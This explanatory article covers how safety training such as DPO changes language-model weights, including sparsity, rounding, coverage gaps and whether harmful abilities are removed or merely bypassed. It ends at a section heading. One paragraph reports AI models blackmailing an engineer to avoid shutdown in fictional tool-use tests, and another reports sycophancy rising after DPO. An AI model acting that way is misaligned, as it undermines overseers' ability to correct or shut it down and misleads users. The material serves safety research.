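# Why safety alignment of some of a model's parameters may not generalise to all of them

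## What safety training changes in a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers first train it on a very large collection of documents, which teaches it some abilities they don't want it to use on request, such as writing malware or explaining how to make a poison. Safety training is any later training meant to make the model decline harmful requests or avoid harmful actions. It uses examples to make small adjustments to the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine what the model computes.

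The examples used in safety training cover only some of what a model can do, and may never exercise its latent abilities, which it does not show in ordinary use. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some evidence suggests that safety training leaves much of the network unchanged and harmful abilities intact, while other evidence suggests that changing a small part of the network is enough to control the behaviour of the whole.

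### The parts of the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

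Each layer adds to the vector in two steps. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector for a pronoun can take up information about the noun it stands for. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. Its units are neurons, and Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, write its output as a sum over them:

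$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_{i} m_i\,v_i,\qquad m_i=f(k_i\cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the vector that arrives at the block. Each neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, which determines the inputs it responds to, and a value vector $v_i$, which determines what it adds to the residual stream. The function $f$ lets strong matches through and damps the rest, and its output $m_i$ is the neuron's activation. GPT-2 medium, the small older model that Lee and colleagues studied, has 24 layers with 4,096 such neurons in each. Newer models use a slightly different block, but Yang, Sondej and colleagues note in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) that a sum of the same form describes it.

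The keys and values are weights, so they stay the same for every input once training ends. The activations vary with the input because they depend on $x$, which depends on everything the earlier layers did. In a mixture-of-experts model, the input also determines which weights are used. A layer has many interchangeable MLP blocks, called experts, and a router chooses the few that process each token.

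### The order of training

Training repeats one step many times. The developer's software computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the model did on some examples. It then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and moves the weight slightly that way. The stages of training use different examples and compute the loss differently.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary documents. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate written examples of good responses. Preference training then uses judgements about which of two or more responses is better. This can be done through reinforcement learning, where the model generates responses and is updated using their scores, or through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate scoring model. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, describes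 recent training recipes as combining supervised fine-tuning, DPO (usually second) and reinforcement learning.

Few developers disclose how much of this material concerns safety. An exception is the Allen Institute for AI, whose Olmo 3 models come with the data for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report pretraining on 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by two much shorter stages on selected documents. The later stages of the Instruct version, the one for ordinary chat, drew on these prompts:

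| Stage | All prompts | Safety prompts | Tool-use prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2,152,112 | 110,295 | 227,579 |
| DPO | 259,922 | 26,671 | none |
| Reinforcement learning | 171,950 | none listed | none listed |

So about 5% of the prompts in supervised fine-tuning and 10% of those in DPO were about safety. (The Instruct model also started from a checkpoint that had already seen some 90,000 safety prompts in a separate round of supervised fine-tuning.)

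Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the measured safety gain in the 7-billion-parameter model. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave the model harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench test set at each stage of training. An automated judge rated 39.0% of the pretrained model's answers unsafe, compared with 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 3.9% at the end. DPO raised the rate, and reinforcement learning then partly reversed the increase. The small rise after DPO may depend on the test, because Ettinger and colleagues' own safety score barely moved over the same stages (89.5, then 89.9, then 87.6). Several of the closest studies of what happens inside the network look at DPO alone, so they don't cover the stage that produced most of the gain in this model.

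Other developers do rely on DPO for safety. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the developers had the supervised model write refusals under a special instruction and used these as the preferred responses. They had also tried refusals written by people, but chose the model's.

### The DPO loss

DPO began as a shortcut for an older method, in which developers first fit a reward model $r(x,y)$ to human comparisons, where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ a response. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

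Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution to that problem. The best model for a given reward gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Turned round, this expresses the reward as $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Under the Bradley–Terry model of choice, the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss with no reward model in it. Let $s(y)$ be the shift in a response's log-probability since this stage began:

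$$s(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The loss, averaged ($\mathbb{E}$) over the training examples, is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,s(y_w)-\beta\,s(y_l)\big)$$

The terms are as follows.

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training examples, each a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred one $y_l$. In a safety example $y_w$ might be a refusal and $y_l$ a set of instructions.
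- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to a response.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the frozen reference model gives to it. The shift $s(y)$ therefore measures how far training has moved that response from its starting point.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference model holds the trained one. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller movement is enough to bring the loss down.
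- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

At the first step the two models are identical, so both shifts are zero, $\sigma(0)=0.5$ and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose that $\beta=0.1$, the value in *Index SLM Technical Report*, and that training raises the log-probability of the refusal by 10 and lowers that of the instructions by 10. The bracket is then $0.1\times 20=2$, $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. The gradient also shrinks, because each example is weighted by the probability of the wrong ordering, as Rafailov and colleagues show, and that probability has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. An example that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore changes the model little.

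The reference model enters the formula only through the probabilities of responses, so it restrains what the model outputs but does not tie any particular weight to its old value. The average runs only over $\mathcal{D}$. If all the prompts in $\mathcal{D}$ are in English, a model that declines harmful requests in every language can have exactly the same loss as one that declines them only in English. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that DPO generates no new answers during training, so the process cannot reach new material that way either. What the model does on other inputs depends on how it happens to generalise.

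### Three meanings of "a subset of the parameters"

The claim that safety training affects only some of a model's parameters can mean three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

A developer may train only some of the weights and freeze the rest. In the simplest version, the software multiplies each update by a mask of ones and zeros. The developer chooses which weights to train, and the question is whether changing a small part of the model is enough for safety training to succeed. The section on where refusal is located in the network covers this question, since a compact safety region would be the natural part to train.

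Or every weight may be free to change while few of them do. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, measure this by update sparsity. If $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ are the $n$ weights before and after a stage of training, then

$$\text{sparsity}(\theta^0,\theta^1)=1-\frac{\lVert\theta^1-\theta^0\rVert_0}{n}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the entries that are not zero. The count depends on numerical precision, and Mukherjee and colleagues treat two weights as equal if they differ by no more than $10^{-5}$. By that standard most weights stayed the same through preference training in every model they examined. The next section gives the measurements, and the section on mixture-of-experts models asks the same question about whole experts.

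The remaining possibility is that many weights change, but only in ways that affect inputs like those in training. Training would then have low coverage, meaning that its inputs exercise only a small share of the network's units, internal directions or uses. Testing for this requires running the model on other inputs, because comparing the weights before and after training cannot settle it. Coverage can be low even when the weight changes are not sparse. Supervised fine-tuning changes most of the weights, as Mukherjee and colleagues found, but its effects can still be narrow. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a model on scenarios built to resemble one of their tests. The model misbehaved less on that test but no less on separate audits. Most of the later sections concern coverage, including those on whether training removes or bypasses an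 ability, the first words of a response, languages, tools and images, and measurement.

### Why an unchanged weight is not an unsafe weight

Safety training can change what a neuron contributes without changing that neuron's weights. In the formula for the MLP block, a neuron contributes $m_i v_i$, and $m_i$ depends on the incoming vector. A change to a few weights in an early layer can alter that vector and so switch off neurons in later layers whose own weights did not change. So even if four-fifths of the weights are the same as they were before safety training, it does not follow that four-fifths of the model is still unsafe.

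Suppose, for example, that the incoming vector has two numbers, the first for how harmful the request is and the second for whether it arrives as a chat message. A neuron with key $(1,0)$ helps to produce harmful instructions, and $f$ returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. A harmful chat request gives the vector $(2,1)$ and an activation of 2. Now suppose that safety training changes one weight in an earlier layer, so that the layer subtracts twice the second number from the first. The vector becomes $(0,1)$ and the activation falls to 0, so the neuron contributes nothing, although its key and value have not changed.

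Something like this does happen in real models. Lee and colleagues used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic, and its toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke it fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights hardly moved, including the value vectors that promote toxic words, but the activations of those vectors dropped. Yang and colleagues later found that DPO shifts activations slightly across all the MLP neurons in four models. (Toxic wording is a simpler target than refusal, so these results illustrate the mechanism and do not show that refusal works the same way.)

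Mukherjee and colleagues provide more direct evidence that training a subset of the weights can be enough. They noted which weights had changed by the end of a full training run, then went back to the start and trained again with all the other weights frozen. The second model was nearly identical to the first and matched or beat it on every reasoning and mathematics task they tried. This is limited evidence about safety, because the tasks did not include harmful requests and the researchers identified the subset from a full run that had already taken place. More importantly, a near-copy of the fully trained model shares any safety gaps that model has.

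The invented case has this kind of gap. Suppose the same harmful request arrives while the model is operating software tools, so that the vector is $(2,0)$. The earlier layer now subtracts nothing, and the neuron fires at full strength. If training had produced a change that responds to the first number, which represents harmfulness, it would have silenced the neuron in both settings. Either change could involve the same number of weights, so the share of weights that changed is a poor guide to whether the new behaviour holds whenever the unchanged parts are in use.

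Olmo 3's safety data comes from three collections of chat prompts, so it commonly covers answering written requests but rarely covers acting through tools. Supervised fine-tuning included more than 200,000 tool-use prompts, but Ettinger and colleagues list these separately from the safety prompts, and the refusals they describe in that material concern missing information or missing tools. DPO included no tool-use prompts. A model trained this way gets plenty of practice refusing to explain how to do harm, but little or none refusing to carry it out. We cannot tell from the data whether the first kind of refusal generalises to the second.

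Anthropic encountered this problem with its Claude 4 models, whose safety data was nearly all chat without tools. In fictional tests where the models acted through tools, they sometimes chose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lack of tool use in the safety data, which they think left the models to fall back on behaviour learned in pretraining. But they also reduced the rate of such behaviour in an experimental model to about zero without any tool-use examples, by training it on a small set of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice.

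Preference training can spread unwanted traits just as widely. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing with the user regardless of the merits) more than doubled after DPO. It attributes such transfer to preference data that is neutral with respect to sycophancy. Safety training can therefore affect rare abilities that its data never mentions, and can have unintended side effects on common ones.

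## Which weights preference training changes, and for which inputs

The more similarly a network represents two inputs internally, the more training on one changes how a layer treats the other. This follows from how training computes weight updates, and it helps explain why safety training affects some abilities that its data never mentions but not others.

### Why an update depends on the training inputs

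Much of a transformer consists of linear layers, which multiply an input vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give an output $y=Wx$. (The keys of an MLP block form one such matrix and the values form another.) Training updates the layer using a vector $g$, whose entry $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the output $y_i$. Since $y_i=\sum_j W_{ij}x_j$, the output $y_i$ changes at rate $x_j$ as the weight $W_{ij}$ changes, so the loss changes at rate $g_i x_j$. The gradient for the whole matrix is therefore the outer product $g\,x^{\top}$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $g_i x_j$.

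Gradient descent subtracts this table from the weights, scaled by a learning rate $\eta$. Let $e_t=-\eta\,g_t$ be the error signal for the training input $x_t$. After $T$ training inputs, the weights are

$$W=W_0+\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t\,x_t^{\top}$$

and the output for any new input $x$ is

$$Wx=W_0x+\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t\,(x_t\cdot x)$$

After training by gradient descent, a linear layer's output for a new input is the sum of two terms. The first is the output the layer would have given before training. The second is the sum of the error signals from training, each multiplied by the dot product of its training input with the new input. If the new input is orthogonal to every training input, the second term is zero and the layer's output is the same as before training. This result dates from the 1960s, and Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) used it in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*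 to trace the predictions of small image and text models to their training examples.

The original term $W_0x$ stays in the sum, and training can only add terms that cancel it. These terms cancel it only for inputs that overlap with the training inputs. (The next section covers a related pattern that Jain and colleagues found in safety-trained models, involving inputs that a layer's weights map to zero.) The correction is also zero where the error signal is zero, and the error signal is nearly zero at the late tokens of a response. In a mixture-of-experts model, training computes no correction for an expert that the router never picks.

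Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and a positive output promotes harmful instructions. Its weights start at $(2,2)$. A harmful request in English gives the vector $(1,0)$, the same request in another language gives $(0,1)$, and a request that mixes the languages gives $(0.6,0.8)$. Safety training uses only the English request and continues until the output for it is zero. The error signals add up to $-2$, so the total update is $-2\times(1,0)$ and the weights become $(0,2)$.

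| Input | Output before training | Output after training |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$, English | 2 | 0 |
| $(0.6,0.8)$, mixed | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| $(0,1)$, other language | 2 | 2 |

The mixed request has a dot product of 0.6 with $(1,0)$, so its output falls by 1.2, 60% of the correction for English. The output for the other language does not change.

Training can leave a gap even when it changes every weight. One of the two weights stayed the same here, but if training had used the mixed request instead, both would have changed, to $(0.32,-0.24)$. The layer would still have given the input $(0.8,-0.6)$, which is orthogonal to the mixed request, the same output of 0.4 as before. Training misses one direction out of two in both cases, although the update sparsity is 50% in the first and zero in the second.

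Exact orthogonality is rare in a real network. The vectors have a thousand entries or more and a safety dataset contains millions of tokens, so almost any new input will overlap with some of the training inputs. Most inputs therefore probably receive part of the correction, like the mixed request and unlike the one in the other language. The size of that part depends on which internal directions the new input shares with the training inputs, and developers don't usually choose or measure this overlap.

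The formula also describes one layer at a time, but a change in an early layer can alter what all the later layers do, as in the previous section's example. In a network with dozens of layers, a correction only has to work in one layer to affect every layer after it.

Most developers use Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's average recent gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that a weight therefore typically moves by about the learning rate at each step, whether its gradient is large or small. If a linear model with two weights is trained on the input $(1,0.01)$, plain gradient descent moves the second weight only a hundredth as far as the first. Adam's first step moves them about equally, so the output for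 $(0,1)$ changes nearly as much as the output for the training input. Adam can therefore spread a correction to inputs that barely overlap with the training data, but it can spread an unwanted side effect just as easily.

### How many weights change

Mukherjee and colleagues compared public models from before and after a stage of training. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same through reinforcement learning or preference training in the ten models of their main comparison. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% the same. These figures use the tolerance of $10^{-5}$ described in the previous section, and an appendix repeats the count with a much smaller one:

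| Model | Method | Same within $10^{-5}$ | Same within $10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO, a relative of DPO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO, reinforcement learning | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO, reinforcement learning | 68.5% | 68.1% |

The choice of tolerance greatly changes the share of weights counted as unchanged for Eurus and Math-Shepherd, but makes little difference for DeepSeekMath. The appendix lists a model outside the main comparison in which only 53.2% of the weights stayed the same, even with the looser tolerance. Most weights are unchanged in all these cases, but the evidence doesn't support a range as precise as "68.5% to 96%".

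The changed weights lie in every layer in roughly equal proportions. The layer normalisation weights, a small set that rescales the vectors, hardly change. But *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that in other models trained with reinforcement learning, most of the changes are in the intermediate layers.

#### How many directions the update affects

The rank of an update is the number of independent input directions it affects. Mukherjee and colleagues found average ranks above 99% of the maximum in the four models they checked. At face value, this means preference training changes how the layers process almost every possible input, which would make the training less likely to miss some inputs.

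The rank of a fine-tuning update counts every direction the update affects, however slightly. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared fine-tuning updates with random matrices of the same shape. In a small model trained with DPO, 96.6% of the update's directions were at least 1% as strong as the strongest, compared with 99.6% for random noise. The two differed much more in stable rank, which gives more weight to the strongest directions: it was 5.3% of the maximum for the DPO update and 43.6% for the noise. The update therefore consisted of a few strong directions and many weak ones.

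Part of that tail can come from rounding when developers store the weights. Altaf found that in the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B, an earlier model from the developers of Olmo 3, only 13% of the directions were stronger than rounding alone could produce. An update can therefore be nearly full rank and still matter for only a narrow set of inputs.

#### Whether different runs change the same weights

Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO twice with different random seeds, and each run changed 36.7% of the weights. If the two sets of changed weights had been unrelated, 36.7% of the weights changed in the first run would also have changed in the second, but the actual share was 60.5%. The overlap also exceeded chance when they changed the training data, and when they compared DPO with PRIME, a reinforcement-learning method, which they ran on different data. They suggest that the pretrained model contains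 a partly reusable subnetwork.

However, two runs can change the same weights in different ways. *Sparsity Curse* reports that the updates of two models trained with reinforcement learning are nearly orthogonal at almost every layer. Altaf compared two DPO runs with different seeds and data samples and found a cosine similarity of 0.084 between their updates, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. If there is a reusable subnetwork, its location is therefore much more consistent across runs than the changes made to its weights.

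#### Whether the changed weights are enough

As described in the previous section, Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model again with only the changed weights free to move. For DPO, 94.0% of the weights in the second model matched those in the first, and for PRIME 90.5% did. These percentages include the frozen weights, which match almost by definition. If about a fifth of the weights were free, as the Tulu 8B figure suggests, the 6% that did not match for DPO would be nearly a third of the free weights. All the weights matched at a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, but with a learning rate as low as $5\times10^{-7}$, training may have moved few of them further than that.

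The test scores are stronger evidence that training a subset of the weights is enough. With DPO, the model trained with some weights frozen averaged 41.9% on reasoning tests, compared with 40.3% for the fully trained model. With PRIME, the corresponding scores on a mathematics test were 72.2% and 69.8%.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used only the pretrained model to choose which weights to train, so they did not need to do a full training run first. They approximated each weight matrix by a simpler one and identified the weights that contributed most to the approximation. They froze the large weights in this group and trained all the others, roughly 70% of the total. Reinforcement learning on mathematics then reached an accuracy comparable with full training. Training only the weights that contributed most gave the worst results of the subsets they tried. A developer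 can therefore choose a sufficient subset in advance, at least for mathematics, but this subset was large, and an arbitrary one would not necessarily have worked.

#### Why some updates are sparser than others

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the penalty for drifting from the reference model keeps the weights from changing. The penalty made almost no difference, since 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with it and 68.8% without it. The model's familiarity with the training text mattered far more. DPO on responses unlike those the model would produce left only about 7% of the weights the same, while supervised fine-tuning on a model's own filtered answers left 91% the same.

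Supervised fine-tuning and preference training therefore differ partly because supervised fine-tuning uses text that is less familiar to the model. If this applies to safety data, training on refusals the model wrote itself, as the Index developers chose to do, should change fewer weights than training on refusals written by people. Some of the comparisons use public models that may also differ in other ways, such as the learning rate, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference.

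### How rounding hides small changes

All of these public models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant bits (two to three decimal digits). The gap between neighbouring numbers is between 1/256 and 1/128 of the number's size. If an update moves a weight by less than half a gap, the stored value does not change. Miahi and Belilovsky's rule of thumb is that a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight is lost.

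For example, for a weight of about 0.01, the nearest bfloat16 value is 0.010010 and the next one up is 0.010071. The smallest visible change is half that gap, about 0.000031 (the rule of thumb gives 0.000039). At a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical of reinforcement learning, one step of Adam moves the weight by about 0.000003, to 0.010013, which rounds back to 0.010010.

The effect of these small steps depends on how the developer stores the weights during training. If the software keeps only the bfloat16 value, it loses every such step and the weight never changes, however long training lasts. Many developers instead keep a second copy in 32-bit numbers, which are far more precise, and round it each time they run the model. The steps add up in this copy, and after 11 in the same direction it passes the halfway point and the rounded value jumps to 0.010071. If the steps point in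 different directions and cancel, the rounded value may never change.

For a weight of 0.0001, the gap between neighbouring values is about 0.0000005, so the same step crosses about six gaps and changes the stored value immediately. But in the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined, the median weight was between 0.010 and 0.018, and about 95% to 98% of the weights were so large that a single step would usually leave the stored value unchanged.

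They then trained these models on mathematics problems. About 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the rounded weights did not change from one step to the next. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, found the same contrast in a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. They looked at the weights before and after each update in four number formats:

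| Format | Weights changed by an update |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46% |
| 16-bit (FP16, finer than bfloat16) | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| 8-bit | 0.07% |

These are averages for single updates, and more weights change over a whole run as the small steps build up. But rounding also explains much of the sparsity at the end of training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their reinforcement learning with 32-bit numbers and got models that performed identically but had no sparsity. Altaf's results cover DPO too. In a first round of fine-tuning, which stored the weights in bfloat16, 77% to 98% never changed. At most 0.001% stayed the same in the later runs, which used 32-bit weights.

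*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning moved the weights of models trained from the Olmo 3 base model by about one representable step. Many weights that look unchanged in such models probably moved slightly too little to show.

#### A stricter count

Rounding also makes the fixed tolerance of $10^{-5}$ unreliable. Zhu and colleagues point out that this tolerance treats 0.000001 and 0.000002 as equal, although bfloat16 can represent more than a hundred values between them. They counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical before and after training. By this test, reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left between 0.6% and 18.8% unchanged.

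They examined different models than Mukherjee and colleagues did, so the test alone does not explain the lower figures. The two lowest, 36% and 38%, are for models trained on a mixture of mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following. In three others that started from the same model but trained only on mathematics or code, between 45% and 54% of the weights stayed unchanged. Broader training data may therefore change more of the weights, but at least one of the two mixed-data models also had an unusually long training run, which would have the same effect. For DPO, Altaf found identical stored values for only 39% of the weights in OLMo 2 1B, about half the share in Tulu 8B.

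#### Whether rounding is the whole explanation

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding amplifies the sparsity but does not cause the underlying pattern. The software they used kept its gradient calculations in 32-bit numbers, yet the visible changes fell in similar places across five runs with different data and methods. They attribute this to the structure of the pretrained weights, which they think steers reinforcement learning towards some parts of each matrix.

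To test this, they rotated the weights in two layers of a model so that each layer computed exactly the same function with different numbers. They then applied reinforcement learning and compared which weights changed with those changed in an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance in the two rotated layers and stayed high in the rest, so the pretrained weights influence where changes appear. But because the rotated layers had computed the same function as before, the location of a change depends partly on which of many equivalent sets of numbers represents that function, and doesn't by itself show what the model has learned.

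The size of the weights may explain some of the 60% overlap between seeds. Zhu and colleagues found that visible changes fall on small weights more often than expected by chance, as the rounding rule implies. Two runs from the same model start with the same small weights, so their visible changes would overlap to some extent even if training treated all weights alike.

The unchanged weights in a released bfloat16 model really are unchanged, because the discarded part of an update has no effect on what the model computes. But nearly all of them received gradients in the runs that Miahi and Belilovsky measured, so an unchanged weight is not evidence that training skipped it. The 32-bit models performed equally well, which suggests that the missing changes were too small to matter for the tasks at hand.

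### What the number of changed weights implies for safety

None of these studies measured safety training separately. Many of the models were trained on mathematics or code, including all of Miahi and Belilovsky's and most of those for which Zhu and colleagues give a sparsity figure. Zhu and colleagues also examined two models trained on human preferences, with DPO and a similar method, and found the same general pattern of changes, but they give no sparsity figure for these two. The closest evidence comes from DPO on general preference data, as in Tulu and OLMo 2, which left 39% to 88% of the weights unchanged.

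Sparsity is also mainly a feature of the later stages of training, not of supervised fine-tuning, which produced most of the measured safety gain in Olmo 3. In OLMo 2 1B, Altaf found that the update from supervised fine-tuning was 9.8% as large as the weights, while the updates from DPO and reinforcement learning were each under 0.5%. Safety training as a whole therefore does not leave most of a model's weights unchanged.

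A small or sparse update can still have large effects. Altaf added random changes to a pretrained model's weights, making the change to each matrix the same size as in the real post-training update. The model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to about 5%, whereas the real update raised it to 64.5% and produced a working assistant. In another experiment, Altaf repeated DPO after swapping the preferred and dispreferred responses in a random half of the examples, so that there was no consistent preference to learn. This model ranked new pairs no better than chance, at 51%, compared with 65% after ordinary DPO, yet the two updates had the same size and almost the same stable rank. If size and stable rank cannot distinguish a model that has learned its preferences from one that has not, they cannot be used to determine how widely a learned refusal applies.

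Shenfeld and colleagues tested more directly whether weight changes predict what happens on inputs outside the training data. They trained a small network to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone, in many different ways, and measured how much worse it became at clothing. The size of the weight change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation, depending on how they measured it. Large changes sometimes did no damage, even though some small ones did. The shift in the network's output probabilities on the digits, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, explained 96%. The same measure explained 71% in language models.

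Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning damage a model's existing abilities when teaching it a new task. At the same level of success on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated tests nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them. They attribute the difference to the training text, because reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of answers that the model already gives, so its outputs change less. They tested only useful abilities, such as programming and general knowledge. A method that preserves these would presumably preserve harmful abilities as well, especially those that the training inputs never elicit. The study did not test whether a refusal learned on one kind of request extends to another.

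## Whether an unwanted ability is removed or bypassed

Safety training can remove an unwanted ability by changing the weights that support it, or bypass it by leaving those weights as they are and changing the signals that reach them. The two resulting models may give the same answers to every test question. But a bypassed ability can reappear when an unusual input still reaches the old weights, and it tends to come back quickly if someone trains the model further.

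### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

Lee and colleagues made an early case for bypassing in their study of GPT-2 medium. To find the weights that promote toxic words, they trained a linear probe, a vector whose dot product with the residual stream predicts whether a text is toxic. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then selected the MLP value vectors that point in nearly the same direction as the probe.

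A value vector raises or lowers the probability of each token in the vocabulary. If a token $w$ has the embedding $e_w$, a neuron that adds $m_i v_i$ to the residual stream multiplies the token's score by $\exp(m_i\, e_w\cdot v_i)$, before the model rescales the scores into probabilities. The product $e_w\cdot v_i$ is the same for every input, so the neuron promotes the same tokens whenever it is active. For the vectors that Lee and colleagues picked, these tokens were mostly swear words and insults. If the product is 0.5 for some insult and the activation $m_i$ is 2, the neuron multiplies the insult's score by about 2.7. If training lowers the activation to 0.2, the factor drops to about 1.1, and the neuron has little effect on the insult's probability, although its value vector has not changed.

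The preference data consisted of 24,576 pairs, each with one toxic and one non-toxic continuation generated from a Wikipedia sentence. DPO stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs. By then toxicity had fallen by more than half, yet all the weights compared, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their values before training. The vectors arriving at the toxic neurons had changed more, all shifting in a similar direction, out of the region where those neurons activate.

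This shift, which Lee and colleagues call an offset, is the sum of tiny changes in the earlier layers. Most of the value vectors in those layers moved in the opposite direction to the offset. They still contribute to it because GPT-2's activation function gives idle neurons a slightly negative activation, which reverses the direction of the vector it multiplies. For example, suppose an input has a dot product of 1.5 with a toxic neuron's key, which has length 1. Suppose also that 4,000 idle neurons in earlier layers have activations of $-0.05$, and that training moves each of their value vectors by 0.01 towards that key. Each one adds $-0.05\times 0.01=-0.0005$ to the dot product. Together they add $-2$, which lowers it to $-0.5$, so the toxic neuron stops firing.

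Lee and colleagues suggested that the penalty for drifting from the reference model makes the changes small and widespread. That explanation now looks doubtful, because Mukherjee and colleagues found that removing the penalty barely affected how many weights changed, although they did not measure how far the weights moved. A small edit to the trained model brought its toxicity back to the original level, so the toxic ability was still there.

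### Which neurons account for the change

The toxic neurons do become less active, but this explains only a small part of what DPO does. Yang and colleagues measured their share by activation patching. They ran the original model while holding chosen neurons at the average activations they had after DPO, and checked how far toxicity fell. They did this for the 256 neurons most aligned with a toxicity probe, and then for four much larger groups:

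| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The GPT-2 scores differ from those of Lee and colleagues because the two studies used different toxicity classifiers. The toxic neurons account for 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. The rest comes from small shifts across all the MLP neurons.

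Yang and colleagues grouped neurons by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity, and by whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. DPO lowered activations in the two groups whose value vectors point towards toxicity and raised them in the two groups whose value vectors point away. For instance, a neuron with a toxic value vector and a negative activation was already subtracting toxicity, and DPO made it subtract more.

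The four groups closely match DPO partly because they include only neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell, which are 52% to 58% of the total. The weak effect of the 256 toxic neurons is better evidence, because Yang and colleagues did not choose those neurons by how DPO changed them. The grouping also treats toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2, for different kinds of toxic language, many neurons counted as toxic in one direction and anti-toxic in another.

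The claim that DPO works mainly by silencing a few toxic neurons has not held up, but the evidence still supports the claim that the ability remains. The value vectors in all four models were almost identical before and after DPO. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO only thinly masks harmful abilities, and that a small disruption anywhere in the network might expose them. The second conclusion is a conjecture, and a mechanism spread over so many neurons might also be redundant enough to survive the loss of some of them.

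### How safety training separates harmful requests from safe ones

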